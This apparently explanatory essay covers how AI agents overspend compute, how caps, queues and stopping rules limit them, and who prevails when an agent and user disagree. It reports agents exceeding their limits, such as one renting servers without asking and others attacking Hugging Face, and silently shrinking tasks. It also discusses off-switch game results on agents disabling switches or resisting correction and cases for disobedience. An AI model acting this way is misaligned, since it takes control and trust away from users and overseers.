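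Agents built on language models can use a great deal of computing. These models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. Bai, Huang and colleagues found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) that an agent fixing a real software problem used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Most of the difference came from the agent rereading its growing record of the work at every step.

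### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a general rule for how much to compute in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do. They treat a computation as an action with a benefit and a cost:

value of a computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of computing

An agent should keep computing while some computation has a positive value, and act once none does.

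To apply this to the drift simulation, suppose the drones have finished searching sector A without finding anyone. They will recharge for 20 minutes and then search either east or west of it. The agent estimates a 60% chance that the crew drifted east. If the drones search the correct side, they have a 50% chance of finding the crew, so searching east has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 chance of success.

The simulation takes 20 minutes and picks the correct side 80% of the time. Following its result gives a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 chance of success, an improvement of 0.10. The agent should run the simulation, because the shared computer would otherwise be idle while the drones recharge, so running it delays almost no other work.

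Now suppose a passing ship reports something orange in the water, and the coordinator wants the computer to go back over the last hour's pictures at once. If a 20-minute delay would lower the chance of a rescue by 0.15, the simulation does more harm than good:

| Situation | Improvement in the decision | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer idle | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Coordinator needs the computer at once | At most 0.10 | 0.15 | At most −0.05 |
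| Computer idle, but agent already 90% sure of east | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The improvement in the second case is at most 0.10 because the simulation is useless if the pictures reveal the crew. In the third case, the simulation can't change the decision, because east would still be more likely even if the simulation pointed west.

An agent that hadn't heard about the ship's report would still conclude that the simulation takes nothing away from the user, and would start it. The rule gives the right answer only if the agent knows what else the user needs the computer for.

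The rule is also hard to follow exactly. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) points out that choosing computations optimally would itself take too much computation, and proposes a program that learns to approximate the best choice. The approximation relies on two simpler quantities that bound the value of information. The lower limit is its value if the agent decides after one more computation, and the upper limit is the value of perfect information. The upper limit alone can rule out some simulations. If the agent knew which way the crew had drifted, the chance of success would be 0.50, or 0.20 higher than without any simulation. So if running a simulation would itself lower the chance of success by more than 0.20, the agent can rule it out without estimating how accurate it is.

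### Runaway spending

Many agents make no such comparison. Avilla (2026) writes in *Budgets*, a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, that "an unattended agent has no natural stopping point on cost." One of Avilla's examples is a coding agent that retries an unreliable test until morning.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. An agent at a financial services company was correcting anomalies in the accounts when it met a corrupted entry that its formatting tool couldn't handle. It kept trying to fix the entry, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions. Fixing the entry was a reasonable sub-goal, but it wasn't worth that much.

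In May 2026, an agent assigned to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists, rented five large cloud servers from Amazon without asking anyone. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, although a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job, as Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

Amazon itself spent $1.8 million on a failed project that used Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with product listings, and took five months to notice that it was over budget, according to TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, puts the overrun at 860%, which means the project cost nearly ten times its budget.

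We can't tell from these cases how common runaway spending is, but they show that it can happen at very different speeds. The accounting agent spent its $50,000 too quickly for most people to step in, so only an automatic limit would have helped. At Amazon, checking the bill monthly might have been enough.

### Fixed caps

A compute budget caps the processing, model calls, time or money an agent may use. Docker's *Budget* describes caps on money, tokens and working time in the company's agent software. Working time includes only the time when agents are active, so the budget doesn't run out while the user is reading or taking a break.

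Anthropic offers a dollar cap on the cost of a session. *Session budgets* explains that the platform adds up the cost of tokens, web searches and running time, and makes no new model requests once the total reaches the cap. It lets a request already under way finish, so a session with a cap of 50 cents might cost 53. An agent can also exceed Docker's limits, because the software checks them only between the agent's turns.

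A cap is good protection against a very large bill, provided it counts the right things. Docker's cost limit leaves out models whose price the software doesn't know, and its counters return to zero when the server restarts. Anthropic says that clearing the conversation in its toolkit for building agents restarts the budget. Branden Jenkins, a chief executive, gave his agent a prepaid balance, but the agent still wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend. According to *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026), Jenkins had set the balance to refill from a card whenever it ran out, so it never stopped the agent.

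A cap on tokens would also have failed to limit most of the DN42 bill, which was for servers. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, mainly the tokens it generates, from its external budget, which covers the money, time and stock its actions commit. An agent that can rent servers or place orders needs limits on both.

Even a complete cap limits how much computing an agent uses but not when the agent uses it. The drift simulation could stay well within its daily allowance and still occupy the computer during the 20 minutes when the coordinator needs it.

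### Priority queues

A priority queue runs jobs in order of importance rather than arrival. With preemption, a more important job can also interrupt one already running. If the coordinator ranks picture analysis above drift simulations, a simulation runs only when no pictures are waiting, and pauses when the coordinator asks for the last hour's pictures again. This works even if the agent has no information about the orange object.

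The ranking can go out of date, though. Once the drones have finished sector A, the simulation may matter more than another look at the old pictures, but the queue will keep putting it last until someone changes the order. If pictures arrive constantly, the simulation may never finish at all. Two remedies are to raise a job's rank the longer it waits and to give it a deadline, such as when the drones finish recharging. The simulation also has to save its progress, or every interruption will waste the work done so far.

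The coordinator should set the ranks, because an agent that ranks its own jobs can move a sub-goal ahead of the user's work. A queue also doesn't limit how much computing an agent uses in total, so the accounting agent could have kept making calls as long as nothing more important was waiting.

### Budgets for groups of agents

Agents can hand parts of their work to sub-agents, which also spend money. If every sub-agent gets its own $5 allowance, an agent that starts ten of them can spend $50. For this reason, Docker makes agents that use the same named budget draw on one shared amount. Anthropic's session budgets also cover all the agents in a session, with no separate cap for each agent.

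With a shared budget, one sub-agent can use up what the others need. At sea, a sub-agent that runs one drift simulation after another could use up the budget before the sub-agent that monitors the radio links has done its work. Separate allowances prevent this but leave some of the budget unused when one part of the work turns out to be easy.

Docker lets users combine a group limit with individual limits, for example $5 for the whole group and $1 for each of ten sub-agents. But the whole run stops as soon as any limit is reached, so one wasteful sub-agent can still stop the useful ones. Someone also has to decide in advance how much to spend on each part of the work, which is hard when priorities may change.

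### Stopping rules

A stopping rule ends work that no longer seems worthwhile, even if money remains. The simplest kind counts failures. A rule to stop after three attempts and tell someone would have saved the financial company nearly all of its $50,000. But a fixed limit will sometimes end a job that was about to succeed.

A more flexible rule is to ask the agent whether it can still finish. Lin and colleagues tested this with five models on a box-pushing puzzle, web searches, software repairs and the management of a simulated warehouse. They recorded each model at work, then showed the same model the record up to each turn and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range or say the task was impossible.

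Stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in runs that failed. It would also have ended some runs that went on to succeed, lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That tradeoff is worthwhile for many office tasks, but in a search at sea, a four-point drop in the chance of finding the crew would outweigh almost any saving in tokens.

The savings would have been larger if the models had recognised failure sooner. In runs that failed, after using 60% of the budget, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time. Their judgement changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

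All five models also underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them, in all four settings. Their estimated ranges contained the true figure about half the time at best. Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at judging them, so a user can't assume that a capable agent will give up when it should.

Bai and colleagues asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use on software problems before starting them. Although the models could inspect the code first, the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match, and all the models tended to guess too low. For GPT-5.2, making the prediction cost less than 6% as much as doing the task, but for two older Claude models it cost more than twice as much as the task.

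People aren't much better at predicting how many tokens agents will use. Experts had rated the same problems by how long a programmer would need, and those ratings were also only weakly related to the agents' token use.

### Approval to exceed a cap

When an agent reaches its cap, a system can ask the user to raise it instead of ending the work. Anthropic's platform pauses a session that reaches its cap and keeps its history and files. If the user raises or removes the cap, the work continues from where it stopped. Docker's software stops the run without offering to continue, on the grounds that the user set the limit deliberately. The user has to edit the settings to raise it.

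Pausing wastes less work and lets the person who knows the current priorities decide. But the job then waits until that person answers, which could be the next morning.

Users should treat an agent's request for more money with some care, because agents usually underestimate their costs. An agent that has spent $20 and asks for $5 more may well need $10. The $20 is gone whatever the user decides, so the user should consider only whether the remaining work is worth what it will probably cost. The agent can help by reporting what it has finished and what the extra money would buy.

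### Telling agents how much they have left

All these controls work from outside the agent. An agent that knows its budget might also plan its work to fit. To test this, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web search agents a running count of the searches and page visits they had used and had left. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with this count and a small budget as it did without the count and a budget ten times larger:

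| Running count shown | Searches and page visits allowed (each) | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

With the count and the larger budget, the agent answered 14.6% correctly. The differences are small, but accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. Without the count, agents often stopped early because they thought they had found the answer or were stuck, and left most of a large budget unused.

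*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) found that telling smaller models their budget was not enough on its own to make them reliably finish tasks within it. The agents carried out requests by writing code over several steps, and were told their total and remaining budget at every step. With 36 steps allowed, the larger of two untrained models completed only 37% of tasks within the limit, and the smaller one 19%.

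Lamb and colleagues then trained the models with rewards that penalised going over budget. Most of these rewards made the models better both at finishing tasks within budget and at keeping to the budget, including with budgets they hadn't met in training. With 10 steps, the models trained this way made about 1.9 calls to other software per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32 steps. Models trained only to finish the task made about one call per step whatever the budget.

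Agents can therefore learn to use less computing, but no method in the study made them keep to every budget. A user who can't accept an overrun still needs a cap that the agent can't exceed.

### Whether tight caps make agents cut corners

The main objection to caps is that an agent short of computing will skip checks or stop halfway, and there is good evidence that this happens. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) gave coding agents different amounts of time to write software tests. With 60 seconds, the average score for producing tests that ran was 10.5% in Java and 5.5% in Python. The agents often didn't have time to write a test, check it and repair it. Scores rose substantially with more time.

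Penalties for exceeding a budget can also make agents too cautious. One reward that Lamb and colleagues tried gave a model −1 whenever it went over budget, even if it completed the task, so failing within budget scored better than succeeding slightly over it. This reward generally produced the best compliance, but its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best method's. When going over budget earned nothing instead of −1, the gap was 3.3 points. Lamb and colleagues suggest the harsher penalty may have made the model hesitate near the limit.

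Anthropic warns of similar behaviour in *Task budgets*, its guide to a countdown that shows Claude how many tokens remain. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task, do a much smaller version of it or stop early with a partial result. An agent that says at the start that it can't do the work within the budget is more useful than one that uses up the budget first. Doing a smaller version without saying so is worse, because the user may think the agent has done the whole task.

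But a larger token budget doesn't always help. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens each to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable programs, and 21 of 60 runs hit the limit. Without the limit, some agents did much better, but most still fell well short for other reasons. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its token limit on about 81% of the cybersecurity tasks it failed. A much higher limit barely changed its success rate.

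Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran each agent four times on the same problem. Accuracy rose slightly from the run that used the least computing to the next lowest, then levelled off. In the runs that used a lot of computing, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. This suggests that an agent that has used far more computing than usual is more likely to be stuck than close to a better answer. It doesn't prove that the extra computing was useless, since a run may use more because it is already going badly.

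A cap should leave enough for the whole job, including checks and a report, but not much more. Anthropic recommends measuring how many tokens typical tasks use without a budget, then starting with a budget that covers 99% of them. It also suggests combining the countdown with a separate, enforced limit, because the countdown is only advisory and the model may exceed it to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt than to complete.

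Some programs can avoid the half-way problem by producing a rough answer early and improving it while they run. A drift simulation could follow a few hundred imaginary floating bodies in the first two minutes, and thousands more if the computer stays free. If the coordinator then needs the computer for the pictures, the agent still has a rough estimate of where to send the drones.

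## Who should prevail when agent and user disagree

A priority queue can settle whose job runs first on a shared computer, but not whether the agent or the user is right about conditions at sea. Suppose the agent predicts that a radio link will soon fail and proposes using one of the four search drones as a relay, which would take it off the search. The coordinator refuses and wants all four to keep searching.

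If the coordinator simply ranks coverage above contact, the choice is theirs, because setting priorities is the user's job. It is harder to say who should prevail when the coordinator and the agent disagree about the facts, since the coordinator may know about a ship and the agent may know more about the link.

### The user's override

In IMPACT, the control station for defending a base, the operator can set aside the working agreement and take full control of a piece of work. Its designers call this power "ultimate override."

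The main argument for letting the operator overrule the software is that in many settings the operator, not the software, is legally responsible for the work and its result. The designers also recommend an override where the software's models are known to be inadequate. They thought operators might be more willing to use automation if they knew they could overrule it.

They also listed the drawbacks of letting the operator override the software. An override ends any shared understanding of how the team will work. The software becomes a narrow technical expert that waits for orders, so everything depends on the operator's initiative. Operators who can always take over may also trust the automation less than they should.

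At sea, a coordinator who took full control just to stop one relay would then have to steer four drones and watch their batteries while studying the pictures. It would be better to overrule that one decision and let the agent continue its other work. Legal responsibility is a good reason to give the coordinator authority, but it doesn't make them better at predicting when a radio link will fail.

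### Intelligent disobedience

A guide dog that sees a car coming will refuse its handler's command to cross the road. Trainers teach dogs to do this, and researchers call it intelligent disobedience. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates should be able to do the same, and describes five steps an agent should go through before it overrides a command:

1. Know the standing objectives, such as keeping the handler safe.
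2. Work out what the user wants at the moment.
3. Infer how the user plans to achieve it.
4. Check whether that plan conflicts with the user's aim or the standing objectives.
5. If it does, suggest another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command.

Much of this falls short of outright refusal. In one of Mirsky's examples, a guide robot could safely take the next turn, but the route leads to a crossing that its handler can't manage. The robot proposes a different route while there is still time to change.

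Researchers at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory use the broader term "rebel agents" for agents that can object to or reject the goals and plans that others give them. *The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017) says such conflicts usually arise because the two sides have access to different information. If so, sharing that information should resolve many of them. But *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) notes that an agent's justification for rebelling could be sincere or deceptive, so a user should ask for evidence that they can check.

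Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, consider when a user should be able to overrule a refusal. They cite five tests that Briggs and Scheutz proposed for a robot that receives a command. Does it know how to do the task? Is it physically able to? Can it do the task now, given its other goals? Does its role oblige it to? Would the task break any legal or ethical norm? Slavkovik and colleagues then sort refusals by reason:

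| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It would be unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It would be inefficient | In an emergency |

The machine has to justify its refusal, and a user who overrules it has to show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the consequences. If the refusal is based on a legal or ethical norm, the two also have to discuss it first.

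This scheme works well for much of the search at sea. The coordinator can overrule the agent if it refuses to keep a drone over the life raft because the drone's battery is low, since there is an emergency and only the drone is at risk. The coordinator can't overrule the agent's refusal to fly a drone into the helicopter's route.

The row on unethical and illegal tasks is less convincing. Slavkovik and colleagues don't let users overrule a refusal that protects bystanders, partly because bystanders can't consent to the risk. But one of their examples of an unethical task is sending phishing emails, whose victims can't consent either and get little protection from a user's acceptance of liability.

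An agent that refuses too readily can also make the work impossible. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a leader who proposes actions and a follower who can block them. Only the follower can tell which are harmful. The follower scores 1 point for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for blocking a harmless one or letting the leader come to harm.

They prove that if a safe path to the goal exists, the best play by both sides reaches it. But they identify "safety traps", situations from which no safe action leads to the goal. In a trap, the follower can block harmful proposals forever and score a point each time. Similarly, an agent that refused to fly in any strong wind would protect every drone but never find the crew. The proof also assumes that the surroundings don't change and that the follower never makes a mistake, neither of which is true of a search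 at sea.

Mirsky would let an agent disobey its user only where the two fully share their objectives and the agent's freedom has clear boundaries, with human designers keeping ultimate control. The agent may therefore still overrule the user, but only under rules that other people have set.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines why an agent that could ignore its user would choose to defer. It considers a robot with three options. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or announce what it plans to do and wait, so that the human can either allow the action or switch the robot off.

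The robot's aim is to benefit the human, but it isn't sure whether the action would. Its gain from waiting is

E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the action's value to the human, with 0 for no action, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action. E is the average over the values the robot thinks U might have. The second term is the most value the robot can expect to achieve alone, by acting if the average is positive and switching itself off otherwise.

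A human who knows U and never makes mistakes will allow the action when it helps and stop it when it does harm. The robot therefore never loses by waiting for the human's decision, and it gains if it thinks the action could either help or do harm. If the robot is certain about U, it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting on its own judgement.

We can apply this to the relay, using the same invented numbers as before. Moving the drone raises the chance of success by 0.0775 if no ship is there and lowers it by 0.0475 if one is. If the agent puts the chance of a ship at 0.4, moving the drone without asking raises the chance of success by an average of 0.6 × 0.0775 − 0.4 × 0.0475 = 0.0275.

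If the agent defers to a coordinator who always decides correctly, it gains 0.6 × 0.0775 = 0.0465, because the drone moves only when that helps. Let e be the chance that the coordinator decides wrongly, whether or not the ship is there. The gain from deferring falls to 0.0465 − 0.0655e, which is more than 0.0275 when e is below about 0.29. The agent should therefore defer to a coordinator who is wrong one time in five, but not to one who is wrong one time in three.

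This limit changes with the agent's confidence:

| Chance that the ship is there | Best choice without the coordinator | Deferring is better if the coordinator is wrong less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Move the drone | 3% of the time |
| 0.40 | Move the drone | 29% of the time |
| 0.62 | Either | 50% of the time |
| 0.90 | Leave it searching | 15% of the time |

When the agent has no idea which of two choices is better, it should defer to anyone who is right more than half the time, but when it is nearly sure, even a very reliable coordinator may not be reliable enough to overrule it. This is reasonable if the agent's confidence is justified, but if the agent is confident and wrong, it will ignore the person who could correct it.

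Sometimes the human should not decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child an off switch. They also warn designers against making an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because it would defer more often but do less useful work.

The result depends on several other conditions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an agent which treats its goal as settled will see human intervention only as interference. It also cites Carey's objection that an agent designed to be uncertain may still resist correction if it has false beliefs about the human's values or rationality. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves acknowledge that if the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may do better to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

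### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the agent knows which version its code will work on. All four combinations are equally likely:

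| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the agent runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since the worst result is a small loss, and waits only when it has code for version 2.0. That policy is worth (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 on average. So even a perfectly rational user can be better off with an agent that sometimes acts without permission.

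Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely make the decision alone. So if the agent can tell the user everything it has observed, the user can decide. This strengthens the case for letting the coordinator decide, provided the agent reports first. A coordinator who already knows about the ship can read "This link will probably fail within ten minutes" in a few seconds, and then has both of the facts that matter.

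In some of their games, however, sharing only some of the information makes the best agent defer to the human less often, whether the human is given more information or the two sides exchange short messages.

The user also has to take the agent's warning seriously. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose program proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that the shelf will collapse, but its supervisor can't see this. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The grab is worth 430 points if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points and would let the robot go ahead.

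The robot can ask her to review the action, but asking carries a 100-point penalty. If she treats the request as routine, she will approve the grab anyway, so the robot has no reason to ask and the shelf comes down. If they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops the grab. If an agent objected to many harmless orders, its user would learn to dismiss its objections.

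### Why an agent with a poor model should obey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what its user wants and acts on that estimate. They prove that blind obedience is best only if the user never gives a mistaken order. Otherwise, a robot with an accurate model of the user does better by sometimes disobeying, and its long-run advantage over the obedient robot is largest with users who make the most mistakes.

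But the result can reverse when the robot's model of its user is wrong. In their simulations, a robot that didn't know about some of what its user cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Including irrelevant considerations was much less harmful. It made the robot more obedient, and the robot still eventually did as well as possible.

When an order makes no sense to an agent, the user may be wrong, or the agent's model may be missing something. For example, if the model used by the agent at sea didn't include passing ships, an order to leave the relay alone would look like a mistake to the agent, even though the coordinator had a good reason for it.

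Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to check whether its model is missing something. The robot obeys its first several orders, ten in their simulation, and works out what it would have done if each had been the first order it ever received. A robot using their preferred method of inference should nearly always agree with a first order, so if it often disagrees, its model is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. In the simulation, this check helped robots with incomplete models and did no lasting harm to the others. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

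### Two systems that overruled pilots

Some aircraft have systems that can override the pilot, with very different results. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, published by the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system. The military was still expanding and upgrading it in spring 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

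Deciding what counts as a save takes some judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents between 2016 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center credits the software with all three, but Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, considers only one a definite save. In the other two, the pilots regained consciousness during the automatic pull-up and helped with the recovery. The Safety Center told Popular Science that these pilots could not have acted in time on their own.

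MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing added the system to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS soon after take-off on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

| | F-16 collision avoidance | Original MCAS |
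|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain | Relied on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time |
| Scope | One brief recovery, at the last moment | Could push the nose down again and again |
| Disclosure | Squadrons brief their pilots on it | Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual |
| Override | Pilots can override it | Pulling back on the control column didn't stop it |

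MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the same surface that the autopilots had moved at Nagoya. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but it would start again seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and then they could move the stabilizer only by turning a separate wheel by hand. The crew of the second aircraft knew about MCAS from warnings issued after the first crash, and they cut the power. By then they were flying so fast that they apparently couldn't turn the wheel.

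The off-switch game helps explain why the collision system should prevail over the pilot and MCAS should not have. Pilots almost never want to hit the ground, and an unconscious pilot can't decide anything. The collision system can therefore act on a nearly certain assumption about what the pilot wants, at a moment when the pilot is very likely to fail. The U.S. Air Force reports that before the system entered service, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. MCAS acted against pilots who were awake and right, as if its assumption were equally certain, even though it relied on a single faulty sensor.

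The two systems had different purposes, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each difference mattered, but Boeing's redesign addresses most of them. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time they show a steep angle, and never moves the stabilizer so far that pilots can't counter it by pulling back on the column. Pilots also train on it.

### Developers' rules for language models

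AI developers' published rules for their models generally let the user decide in ordinary disagreements. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model should point out briefly and respectfully when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's longer-term goals. Once the user has explained or shown that they understand, the model should respect their position. For longer tasks, the rules call for an agreed scope of autonomy that covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue and which side effects it may cause.

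Anthropic's 2026 document similarly tells its models to say when a plan looks mistaken but to respect the final decision of the people they work for. A model may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it should do so openly. It must not deceive people, secretly do poor work or resist being stopped. Ideally, it should object before starting, because a half-finished task can do more harm than one never begun.

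Both sets of rules allow a model to refuse an order, but not to take control as the F-16's system does. At sea, an agent following these rules could refuse to fly a drone into the helicopter's route. If the coordinator turned down the relay, the agent could explain why it expected the link to fail, but should then leave the drone where it was.

Published rules describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models may not follow them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went ahead after recognising that the attack was unethical, so a user who needs to be able to overrule an agent should also have a control that works without the agent's cooperation.
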